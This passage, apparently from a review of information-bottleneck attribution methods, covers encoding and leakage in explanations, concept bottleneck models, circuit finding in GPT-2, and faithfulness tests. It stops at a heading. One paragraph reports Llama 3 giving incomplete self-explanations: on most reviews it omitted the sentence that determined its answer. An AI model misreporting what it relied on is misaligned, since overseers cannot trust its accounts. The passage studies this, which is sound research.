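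A selector can also encode the label with words that do predict it. Take the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector could infer the verdict on the film from "not great" and then show only "terrible", which is generally a stronger sign of a bad review. A predictor trained on random subsets would predict a bad review from that word, although it describes the reviewer's day. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built two deliberate schemes of this type for film reviews. One picked words that correlate with the verdict being encoded, and the other queried the evaluator to find words that would produce that verdict. With long enough selections, EVAL-X failed to flag either scheme.

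Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a multiple of the information added by the choice of inputs. With their multiplier of 20, the encoding explanation in the table falls to −3.57 and the others keep their scores. Puli and colleagues also prove that a large enough multiplier will rank any given non-encoding explanation above any given encoding one. In practice, estimating the added information requires another trained model, and errors in that estimate are also multiplied by 20.

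They used the score on explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review contained one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, and some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to list all the words it had used, but on more than 70% of the reviews it listed the adjective that applied to the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

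### Revealing one part at a time

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, look for a selector whose choice of inputs reveals nothing about the label or the hidden inputs beyond what the shown values reveal. This holds exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values it shows.

Their example has two independent fair bits, and the label is their sum. The selector shows the first bit if both are 1, nothing if both are 0, and the second bit otherwise. Each of the four inputs produces a different display:

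| Bits | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first bit is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second bit is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second bit is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector shows an average of only three-quarters of a bit per input, yet a predictor can recover the label and both bits every time. This would be impossible if the choice of which bits to show carried no information about their values, because the sum depends on both bits.

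The proposed method, SUWR, starts with everything hidden. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop or what to reveal next. It can never hide a value again once it has revealed it. A hidden value cannot influence the selection because the selector has no access to it. In the chest-pain example, SUWR would have to reveal troponin before using the result to choose between the scan and the X-ray.

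The drawback is that the first choice cannot depend on the input. Selecting in steps suits a medical examination, where a doctor orders one test and then decides on the next. It suits photographs less well, because the selector must start with the same part of every image, or a random part, and may reveal a lot of background before it finds the animal.

### Separate encoders and fitted masks

The risk of encoding depends on what controls the selection and on whether the network that reads the result can learn the code.

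| Design | What controls how much of a part gets through | Can the reading network learn a code for information from other parts? |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, VIBI and bottlenecked rationales | The whole input | Yes |
| REAL-X | The whole input | No, because it trains on random subsets |
| SUWR | Parts already revealed | There is no hidden information to encode |
| Distributed bottleneck | That variable alone | There is no such information in the code |
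| Fitted noise mask | The whole input and the target class | No, because its weights are fixed before the search |

In Murphy and Bassett's distributed bottleneck, the encoder for X_i takes only X_i as input, so p(u_i|x) = p(u_i|x_i). Once X_i is known, its code adds no information about the other variables or the label. A code for postcode may still contain information about race, but only information that the postcode itself contains.

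An encoder can still convey information by sending nothing. For example, the encoder for income might send a value only if the income is low, so a blank means the income is high. Oosterhuis and colleagues would count this as leakage because a hidden value influences what the selector shows. In the distributed bottleneck, it doesn't distort the attribution, because the bits conveyed by the blank came from income and are counted towards it.

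The bottleneck also can't hide a controlling variable. With the three bits a, b and c, the decoder can get c only from the code for c. If each encoder must send its bit in full or not at all, the best solution for β below about 0.18 sends all three bits, whereas a selector could get the same accuracy by showing only one. This guarantee no longer holds if an encoder receives several variables at once, such as a word together with its neighbours.

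A fitted noise mask depends on the whole image, and it can also depend on the target class, because the search for the mask uses that class. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, masks fitted to the correct label corrected most of ResNet-50's mistakes, while masks predicted from the image alone lowered its accuracy. The extra correct answers therefore probably came from the label supplied to the search.

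Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that any attribution computed for a chosen class can leak that class, because it can hide the evidence for other classes. In their example, the full hospital notes imply a 55% chance that a patient will be readmitted, but hiding the word "denies" in "denies chest pain" could make the chance appear to be 80%. Using the model's own prediction as the target stops the true label from leaking on average, but the explanation can still make the predicted class look too certain. They recommend attributions that preserve the probabilities of all classes. A noise mask could do this if the search compared the network's full output with and without noise instead of rewarding one class.

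A fitted noise mask is much less likely to contain an arbitrary position code like the grey pixel. The network's weights don't change during the search, so the network cannot learn that an open top-left corner means "cat". But the mask might still form patterns that the network already recognises. For example, a round opening over plain metal could look like a wheel.

Studies of other attribution methods show that the shape of a mask can contain class information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found significant leakage for popular methods on real data. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) used logic problems, where the information available from the visible inputs is known exactly, and found that masks often carried extra information when the problem involved exclusive-or. These results show that a newly trained network can find the information,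 but not that the original network uses it. Direct measurements for noise-injection masks are hard to find. A simple test would be to apply the mask from a cat photograph to images of other animals. If the network still predicted "cat", the mask would be supplying part of the answer.

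## Bottlenecks between the parts of a model

The methods so far score parts of the input or locations in a layer. A bottleneck can also limit the information that one part of a network passes to another. The number of bits that pass through each connection then shows which internal connections the network uses, but linking those connections to the input takes a further step.

### Messages between image patches

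A vision transformer keeps a running representation of each image patch, called its residual stream. Every block of the network updates the streams in two steps. First, a few attention heads each collect information from all the patches and add an update to every patch's stream. Then a small network refines each stream separately, so information can travel between patches only through attention.

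Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, put bottlenecks on that route in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks of three heads. Each of the 36 heads has its own encoder, which turns the head's update for a patch into a noisy Gaussian code. A decoder rebuilds the update from the code, and only the rebuilt version enters the stream. The training loss is

L = L_class + β Σ D(p(u|Δ) ‖ r(u))

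where L_class is the cross-entropy, Δ is one head's update for one patch, u is its code and r(u) is a standard normal. The sum runs over all heads and patches. This is the summed penalty of the distributed bottleneck, applied to heads instead of input variables. The network trains with the noise in place, unlike a network that receives noise only after training.

If β is high enough to block every message, the network processes each patch separately. It averages the patches' streams before it classifies the image, so the prediction in effect combines a separate vote from each patch. Murphy used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In a model without attention, the votes within one image were often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 classes. That model was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for an unmodified ViT-Tiny. The bottlenecked models' accuracies fall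 between these two figures, and at β = 0 they are within about a percentage point of the unmodified model's.

The first bits helped most: an average of one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and one nat per patch raised it by only about two more. With 196 patches per image, these averages are about 28 and 283 bits per image. Naming one of 100 classes takes only 6.6 bits, but the totals can overstate the information sent, because the KL term is an upper bound and the sum counts a message once for every patch that receives it. Even at one nat per patch, the model had closed less than half of the nine-point gap.

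Under a strong penalty, most heads stopped transmitting. Murphy counts a head as active if its KL cost exceeds 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation images. By that count, one head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01.

These values of β are probably on a different scale from the earlier ones. Under the exact loss, a single bottleneck closes by β = 1, so a head that stays open at β = 10 suggests that the training code averages the penalty over patches instead of summing it as the formula does.

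### What the first head signals

In the β = 10 model that Murphy examines most closely, the active head is in the last block. Almost nothing has passed between patches before then, so what the head collects from each patch depends only on that patch's own pixels and position. This isn't true of deep layers in an ordinary transformer. The head's code also uses only one dimension, so each message is a single positive or negative number. For 99% of patches, the message carried less than 0.5 nats of information.

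Patches with strongly negative messages tended to belong to repeating patterns. To test whether repetition was the cause, Murphy picked one patch in each of 1,024 images and pasted copies of it at 4, 16 or 64 random places in the same image. Adding more copies made the message to the original patch more negative, and the head attended to the copies. One of the four active heads at β = 4 behaved the same way, while another showed no consistent shift.

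This is stronger evidence than a set of striking examples, because Murphy changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. However, the 64 pasted copies cover about a third of the image, so they remove much of its other content. The head that did not respond is a partial control, since it shows that pasting alone doesn't shift every message. Pasting the same number of unrelated patches would be a cleaner control.

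All three models trained at β = 10 from different random starts had an active head that appeared to respond to repetition. Murphy compared these heads' messages by treating each head as a soft sorting of patches and measuring how much information two sortings share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three heads agreed closely. A similar message appeared less clearly in one head at β = 4 and one at β = 1. The agreement is reassuring because training with a penalty on bits can settle arbitrarily on one of several interchangeable channels, as it did with duplicate columns.

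The method attributes information to a head and to the patch that receives its message, so a map of the bits shows where context arrived, which may be far from its source. Attention weights suggest a source but don't measure how much information came from it. The copying test shows what triggers the message but doesn't show how the classifier uses it.

Murphy tested only one small model, and each β needed a separate run of 1,000 passes through the training data, whereas the method for tables produces a series of models in one run. More seriously, the readable models are less accurate. Murphy could work out what a single head was signalling at β = 10, but found few strong similarities between the four active heads at β = 4 and the fourteen at β = 1. Understanding the first head may therefore be of little help in understanding a model that uses all 36.

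### Concept scores that carry too much

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make predictions from concepts that people can name. One network turns a photograph of a bird into scores for concepts such as "black wings", and a second network predicts the species from those scores. Training usually needs labels for the concepts as well as the species. A user can correct a wrong concept score, which may change the predicted species.

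Ordinary training doesn't limit how many bits pass through the bottleneck. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and the first network scores every crow 0.90 for "black wings" and every raven 0.95. A reader sees "black wings" in both cases, but the second network can use the difference in scores to tell the species apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes this problem, called leakage, as scores encoding more than the probability that a concept is present.

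*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage. For a concept with true value C_i, the model's score Ĉ_i leaks information about the task Y if I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y), and about another concept C_j if I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j). In a set with equal numbers of crows and ravens, the true value of "black wings" carries 0 bits about the species, and the score carries 1 bit.

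### A penalty on information about the image

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce leakage by penalizing I(X;C), where C is the concept scores. The first network outputs a mean and a spread for each score, and the second receives a random draw with that mean and spread. One version of the loss adds β times an estimate of I(X;C). The other uses a bound that doesn't include a separate estimate of I(X;C).

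They added these penalties to several existing types of concept model. For a standard type with continuous scores, in which both networks train together, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | No penalty | Bound | Estimate | Model without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 91.9% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| aPY (varied objects) | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

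The improvement on aPY was large. On AwA2 the changes were small, and some other types of concept model got worse. On CUB, longer training mattered more than the penalty. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised the plain model to 79.5% and the penalised models to about 81%.

One of the two leakage measures, the Oracle Impurity Score, compares how well a concept's score predicts other concepts with how well its true value does. On CUB it fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 for the same type of model. For models with yes-or-no concepts and separately trained networks, it fell only from 3.77 to 3.58 or 3.69, which is within the spread between runs. The second measure, for leakage spread across several concepts, fell from 66.3 to 62.3 in the standard type.

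It's less clear that compression caused these improvements. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the plain concept models retained less information about the image than the penalised ones. They suggest that the plain models compress indiscriminately and lose useful features. But I(X;C) was higher in the models trained with a penalty on it, so the penalty is very unlikely to have improved them by lowering I(X;C).

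Two other results suggest the same thing. Accuracy barely changed as β rose from 0.1 to 0.9, though Galliamov and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive. The version without a separate information estimate also reduced leakage about as much as the version with one. The added noise may account for some of the gain. A model with the same noise and β = 0 could test this.

### Charging only for the leaked bits

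Penalising I(X;C) has another drawback. For any score that the model computes from the image alone,

I(Ĉ_i;X) = I(Ĉ_i;C_i) + I(Ĉ_i;X|C_i)

The first term on the right is the information that the score should carry about its concept, and the second is all other information it carries about the image. Penalizing the total therefore discourages the score from carrying either kind.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) penalises only the second term. Its reference distribution is a Gaussian centred at +3 if the concept is truly present and at −3 if it is absent. If the code and the reference both have a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence in nats is half the squared distance between the code's mean and the reference's centre. It is zero for all images with the concept only if they all get the same mean, which would remove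 the difference between crows and ravens.

To measure leakage, they withheld some factors from the concepts and checked whether a separate network could recover them from the codes. The leakage figures below give the percentage of uncertainty about the withheld factors that the codes remove, beyond what the concepts explain. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape.

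| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept model | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The strong penalty eliminated the measured leakage on the two simpler datasets, but accuracy fell sharply because the concepts contain little information about an object's shape. The ordinary model must therefore have got its near-perfect accuracy from leaked information. On CUB, the strong penalty removed only about a third of the leakage and lowered accuracy by four points.

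A low leakage score can be misleading. With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly, which it could not have done from the concepts alone. The score measured leakage of the withheld floor and wall colours but not of the shape, so the shape could still leak in full.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping, because real concept sets are rarely complete. A model without the concept "scales", for example, may need leaked information to recognise reptiles. Such leakage can be harmless if predictions still improve when a person supplies the correct concepts. This is a good argument for someone who mainly wants an accurate model that people can correct.

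Espinosa Zarlenga says that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This argument is weaker for attribution, because if nothing leaks or bypasses the concepts, they do account for the prediction, however inaccurate it is. If other information leaks in, readers can't tell from the scores how much of the prediction depends on the concepts.

Even without leakage, the bottleneck shows which concepts a prediction relies on, not which parts of the image. The first network sees the whole photograph, so it might infer "black wings" from the beak or the background. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier heat maps by Margeloiu and colleagues as evidence that a concept score can be accurate even if it depends on features outside that concept.

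### Heads and connections in language models

Researchers also use bottlenecks to find the circuit behind a language model's behaviour, the small set of components responsible for it. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) do this with a trained GPT-2 in *IBCircuit*. They mix noise into each attention head's output, as Schulz and colleagues did with image features. Each head keeps the same share λ of its signal for the whole task, whereas Schulz and colleagues used a new λ for every example.

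The search adjusts all the λ values together to minimise

D(original output ‖ noisy output) + β × information cost

and the heads with the highest λ form the circuit. Another version gives a λ to each connection between components. The search preserves the model's full output probabilities instead of rewarding a chosen answer, which removes one way for a fitted mask to leak that answer.

Bian and colleagues tested two GPT-2 behaviours for which earlier researchers had proposed circuits. In the first, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

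On the names task, the method recovered the earlier circuit better than three alternatives. On the years task, it did worse than ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect on the output. Bian and colleagues suggest that the years task is harder because it has many correct answers. Agreement with an earlier circuit is only a consistency check, since that circuit came from other experiments on the model and may be incomplete.

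A more direct test replaces the activity of the excluded parts with activity from altered prompts. Small sets of heads chosen by IBCircuit worked well on the names task, but ACDC's small sets worked better on the years task. When choosing connections instead of heads, IBCircuit did better than ACDC on both tasks. The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, so there is still no evidence from models of current size.

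The λ values rank heads or connections, but they don't show how many bits to assign to each. In the published formula, the information cost includes the square of a sum over all components, so a positive deviation in one head can cancel a negative one in another. Redundancy is also a problem, because the search may keep only one of two heads that do the same job. A selected head shows where in the model the behaviour depends on a signal, but not which words of the prompt produced that signal.

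A bottleneck can also sit in a separate network that monitors the model. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for hallucinations in models that describe images, such as mentions of objects that aren't there. At each generated token, a detector compresses the outputs of all the attention heads into one noisy code and predicts whether the token is a hallucination. On M-HalDetect, a test with generated descriptions, the detector scored a random hallucinated token as more likely to be a hallucination than a random accurate one 86.7% of the time, averaged over four models, compared with 84.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

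The code mixes all the heads, so its bits can't show which head mattered. Zhang, Wu and colleagues instead calculate how much the detector's risk score would change if each head's output grew or shrank slightly. When the risk is high, they weaken the most influential heads and generate the token again. They also switch off the detector's noise after training, so the KL penalty no longer limits what the detector can use.

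These head scores show which heads led to the detector's warning, but those heads may not have caused the hallucination, since a head could carry a trace of an error that arose elsewhere. Weakening the heads is a better test of causation, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that it reduces hallucinations more than earlier methods do. To show that the detector picked the right heads, though, weakening them would have to reduce hallucinations more than weakening the same number of heads chosen at random.

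## Tests of whether the attributions are faithful

The simplest check on any attribution is to compare the effect of changing the high-scored parts of the input with the effect of changing the same number of random parts. If the scores are faithful, changing the high-scored parts should affect the prediction more. Researchers built several tests on this idea for older attribution methods and later applied them to bottleneck methods, mostly to noise-injection attributions for images. The tests often disagree, and a method can do well on one for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

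### Removing the highest- and lowest-scored parts

In a removal test, the researcher cuts an image into square tiles, ranks them by their total attribution, and blanks them one at a time. The class probability should fall quickly when the highest-ranked tiles are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first. Schulz and colleagues plotted both curves and used the area between them as the score. They scaled the probabilities so that 1 is the network's average on the original images and 0 is its average on fully blanked ones. A random ranking scores 0, because the order then makes no difference.

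The test needs both highest-first and lowest-first removal because networks can change their answers after small, meaningless changes to the input. A ranking could do well on highest-first removal by placing fragile tiles at the top instead of informative ones. In lowest-first removal, a ranking does well if the remaining tiles hold enough evidence for the class.

In 2020, Schulz and colleagues used this measure and two others to compare their method with ten baselines on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The second measure was overlap with boxes drawn around objects. For the third, Sensitivity-n, they hid n random pixels, added up the pixels' attribution, and recorded how far the class score fell. They repeated this 100 times per image and calculated the correlation between total attribution and the fall in score. The researchers report that their method was best in five of the six combinations of measure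 and network.

The table gives removal and box scores for some of the methods. Guided backpropagation traces the prediction back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Grad-CAM highlights locations in a late layer whose features raise the class score, and Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

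| Method | ResNet-50 removal, 8-pixel tiles | ResNet-50 removal, 14-pixel tiles | VGG-16 removal, 8-pixel tiles | VGG-16 removal, 14-pixel tiles | ResNet-50 boxes | VGG-16 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
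| Layer-wise relevance propagation | – | – | 0.462 | 0.467 | – | 0.441 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Predicted noise mask | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Fitted noise mask (β = 10/k) | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

In the removal test, the fitted mask is well ahead of integrated gradients but only slightly ahead of Guided Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, it leads Guided Grad-CAM by 0.027 or 0.009, depending on the tile size. On ResNet-50 the two nearly tie, and this is the only case where Schulz and colleagues do not claim a win. They also tuned their method for the best removal score but ran the baselines with the settings their inventors had suggested. This difference in tuning could easily account for a lead of 0.009.

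On Sensitivity-n, the fitted mask scored highest when the test hid more than about 2,000 pixels. With fewer hidden pixels, a baseline that blanks one 8-pixel tile at a time and records the drop in the class score did better. It scored perfectly for small n because its attributions are by definition the drops that the test measures. When the test hid single pixels instead of tiles, all the correlations were so low that the methods were hard to tell apart. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that faithfulness correlation, a close relative of Sensitivity-n, also did little to separate the 13 methods they compared.

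A noise mask shares the tile baseline's advantage to a lesser degree. The search for a mask looks for a small set of locations that preserves the prediction, and lowest-first removal checks whether a small set of tiles does. The mask's good score is evidence that the locations it keeps are sufficient for the prediction, but weaker evidence about whether the network relies on anything else.

*Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* tested for omitted features with an inverse method, which looks for the smallest set of features whose removal destroys the prediction. On chest X-rays, deleting the regions it found changed the output more than deleting those found by the original method. One X-ray had several areas with the highest severity score. The original method marked two of them, which were enough for the prediction, while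 the inverse method marked them all. A removal test that keeps only the top-scored regions would not reveal this omission.

Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA, the later input-level method, by adding pixels to a blank image, or deleting them from a complete one, in order of attribution. On 2,000 ImageNet images, it beat six other methods, including the original noise mask. For text, Jiang and colleagues reported in 2020 that their noise masks for BERT outperformed two other methods on four datasets: integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input. All of these results come from the people who proposed the winning method, and the networks they tested are now old.

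### Overlap with object boxes

Schulz and colleagues ran the box test on 11,849 ImageNet images in which the object's box covers less than a third of the picture. For a box of n pixels, they measured what share of the n highest-scored pixels fell inside it. The fitted mask beat the best baseline by 0.152 on each network, a far larger margin than in the removal test, so most of the method's clear advantage in 2020 comes from the box test.

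The bounding-box test has the weakest connection to faithfulness, because a box shows where the object is, not which pixels the network uses. Schulz and colleagues themselves give the example of a map that highlights the tracks instead of the locomotive. If the network recognises trains by their tracks, that map is correct but will score badly.

The chest X-ray study compared two classifiers that differed in how much weight training gave to the rarer positive labels. They ranked patients almost equally well (0.790 and 0.788, where guessing gives 0.5), but the same attribution method had an average overlap with the doctors' boxes of 0.024 for one and 0.065 for the other. A low overlap can therefore result from the model rather than the attribution method.

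The ranking also depends on how one measures overlap. Zhang and colleagues tried many cut-offs instead of one, and at each divided the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above the cut-off. InputIBA scored highest at 0.476, while guided backpropagation scored 0.421 and the original noise mask scored 0.356. On the same network, VGG-16, the noise mask had scored 0.593 on the 2020 measure and guided backpropagation 0.373. Zhang and colleagues blame the mask's coarse resolution. Schulz and colleagues had also tried summing all the attribution inside the box, and plain gradients scored highest on ResNet-50. They rejected that measure because a few pixels with extreme scores could dominate the sum.

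Newer work has also found problems with the box test. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and related methods had the highest box scores on convolutional networks and most vision transformers. When they replaced the boxes with exact outlines of the objects, the advantage largely disappeared. They attribute this to saturation, where many maps get high scores and the measure no longer separates precise maps from vague ones.

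On medical images, the noise mask has had mixed results. On one set of chest X-rays, it tied with plain gradients at 0.114 for box overlap, which is the area shared by the map and the box divided by the total area they cover. Combining masks from three layers raised this to 0.189. Box overlap and deletion ranked the original and inverse masks in opposite orders on these X-rays. The inverse mask scored only 0.088 for overlap, but it did better than the original when the researchers deleted the regions each mask found.

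Doctors' opinions of a map, like bounding boxes, can't establish that it shows what the model relied on. In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021), Demir, Irmakci and colleagues showed four physicians noise-mask and Grad-CAM maps for 30 lung scans of Covid-19 patients and healthy people. The physicians preferred the noise mask in most cases. But the classifier being explained was right on only about 74% of the test set, so a map that always pointed to the lesions would not necessarily describe how it decided. Demir and colleagues also found that the mask tended to cover too little of the diseased area, as expected from a search for the smallest sufficient region.

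### Randomising the network's weights

If an attribution describes a model, it should change when the model changes. The randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, usually from the last layer back towards the input. After each step, it compares the new attribution map with the original using a measure of visual similarity in which identical maps score 1.

The bottleneck methods pass the randomisation test. Schulz and colleagues found that randomising only the last layer lowered the similarity between the fitted mask's maps and the originals by about 0.4, and the similarity for integrated gradients fell by more. Maps from guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation stayed similar even when much of the network was random. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 images and found that the similarity for InputIBA dropped rapidly towards zero.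 Wang and colleagues report that their maps for CLIP also changed, especially once the randomisation reached the layer with the bottleneck.

That last detail probably arises because a unit's KL divergence depends partly on its activation, and randomising later layers leaves the activations at the bottleneck unchanged. Part of the map can therefore survive until the randomisation reaches the bottleneck.

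Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a program that used the network's weights to generate random scores would pass easily, and its maps would explain nothing. Failing is more informative. Guided backpropagation fails, yet in the 2020 table it beats integrated gradients on removal by about 0.09 on ResNet-50, and it tied for second place in the box test by Zhang and colleagues. A map that hardly depends on the weights can therefore do well on both the removal and box tests, which is probably the best reason to distrust a high score on either one alone.

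### When the network has never seen such an input

A more basic problem with most of these tests is that they change the network's input or layers in ways that did not occur in training, such as covering parts of a photograph with grey squares or filling a layer with noise. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar change itself.

A small example separates the two. Suppose two columns in a credit table always agree, so both are 0 or both are 1, and a model computes

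X_1 + 10(X_1 − X_2)

On every training row the second term is zero, so the output equals X_1. If we blank X_2 by setting it to 0 in a row where both columns are 1, the output jumps from 1 to 11. A removal test would show a very large effect for X_2, although blanking it removed no information that wasn't also in X_1. The jump occurs because blanking X_2 creates a row that cannot occur in the data.

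The problem affects noise-injection attributions twice, because the search for the mask runs the network on noisy features and the removal test then runs it on damaged images. Matching the noise to each unit's mean and variance keeps each unit in its usual range, but the combination of values across units can still be unusual. Removal tests also differ in how they fill the removed regions. Schulz and colleagues replaced tiles with a constant value, Zhang and colleagues used zeros, and the chest X-ray study used a blurred copy of the image, so scores are hard to compare even when the tests share a name.

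The two main ways around this are to train a new network on the damaged inputs or to train with the bottleneck from the start, as Murphy and Bassett do. Either way, the result describes a different model from the original.

### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deletes the highest-scored pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted pixels must have held information that the remaining pixels did not. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the drop, because the new network was trained on images with pixels deleted.

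Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, because retraining on ImageNet for each method and each amount of removal would have taken too much computation. With integrated gradients, DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and guided backpropagation, accuracy stayed high until 70% of the pixels were removed. Both bottleneck methods found pixels whose removal did lower accuracy. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better.

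Zhang and colleagues suspected that these two rival methods scored better because their maps are smooth. When they blurred the InputIBA map, the gap closed. The blur added no information about the network, so smoothness itself seems to improve ROAR scores. One plausible reason is that a new network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot do this for a whole missing region.

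The larger drawback is that the retrained network is a different model. If the original network looks only at the left dog in the earlier photograph of two dogs, a faithful map highlights that dog. ROAR deletes it, the new network learns to use the right one, and accuracy stays the same, so the map fails the test although it was correct. ROAR measures whether the deleted pixels held information found nowhere else in the data, but the original model may have relied on information that exists in two places. ROAR can also err because the shape of the deleted region may reveal the class to the new network.

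Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, offer one of the few comparisons by researchers who were not promoting one of the methods, although two of them had helped to develop InputIBA. They compared Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, the original noise mask and InputIBA on models that diagnose types of leukaemia from images of a patient's blood cells. The winner depended on the dataset and the test:

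| Dataset | Best under ROAR | Best under insertion and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 106 patients, two types of leukaemia | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| 242 people, four types and a healthy group | Relevance propagation and noise mask | Relevance propagation and InputIBA |

These results usefully qualify the clear wins reported in 2020 and 2021, but they are noisy. The models were right only 65% and 68% of the time, and on the smaller dataset accuracy varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so small differences between retraining curves mean little.

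### The same method in two laboratories

The results for image-text models depend heavily on who runs the test. To measure the drop in confidence, Wang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring half of a caption's words, blanked the rest, and recorded how far CLIP's match between caption and image fell. A smaller drop is better. Zhu and colleagues later used the same measure on the same kind of CLIP model and captions from the same collection to show that their narrowing bottleneck was an improvement.

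| Method | Drop reported by Wang and colleagues | Drop reported by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise mask by Wang and colleagues | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| Attention-based method by Chefer and colleagues | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| RISE, which tries many random masks | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Plain gradients | 1.78 | 1.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.19 | 1.80 |
| Narrowing bottleneck | – | 0.27 |

The noise mask ties for first place in the first column. In the second, it falls to second from last because its score is worse and every other method's is better. It was also second from last of eight methods on the text of the other two datasets that Zhu and colleagues used. The samples of captions differed, but that should have affected the other methods too. The settings are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues tuned the layer, β and the noise size for their method and warn that it is sensitive to them, and a competitor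 has less reason to tune them well.

The noise mask did better on images. When Zhu and colleagues measured the drop in confidence, it ranked second to their own method, the narrowing bottleneck, on two of the three datasets. Their method was best or tied for best on ten of the twelve confidence measures across images and text, but this advantage also depends on their settings. On ImageNet captions, its drop was 0.42 at layer 9, which they chose, but 2.42 at layer 6, where five of the seven rival methods would have beaten it.

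The image version of this measure multiplies each pixel by its attribution and measures how much the match drops. A map that assigns 1 to every pixel explains nothing, but it leaves the image unchanged and so gets a perfect drop of zero. Wang and colleagues also report the share of images for which the match improves after the multiplication. The all-ones map would score zero on this second measure, so the two measures are only useful together.

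Wang and colleagues also ran a version of ROAR, which Zhu and colleagues skipped because it takes so much computation. They fine-tuned CLIP on damaged pairs of images and captions and measured how much its loss rose. On general captions, deleting the words their method scored highest raised the loss by 60%, compared with 54% for the best alternative. On chest X-ray images, the figures were 39% and 25%. On the X-ray reports, their method's lead was within measurement error.

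This version tests the fine-tuned model on undamaged pairs, whereas the original ROAR also damages the test data. Every method therefore gets the same test set, but the fine-tuning and test inputs no longer match, which brings back some of the unfamiliarity that retraining was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues also show how to choose their method's settings by this score, though a method tuned this way then has to be evaluated with a different test.

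The CLIP image encoder in these experiments is a vision transformer, so they provide some evidence about transformers, but there is little broader evidence. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably hold on transformers. The strong scores on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are both convolutional, therefore do not show how well bottleneck methods work on transformers. None of the 13 methods was a bottleneck, so the benchmark does not cover the shared mask that Hong and colleagues designed for vision transformers in 2025.

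### Planting a feature

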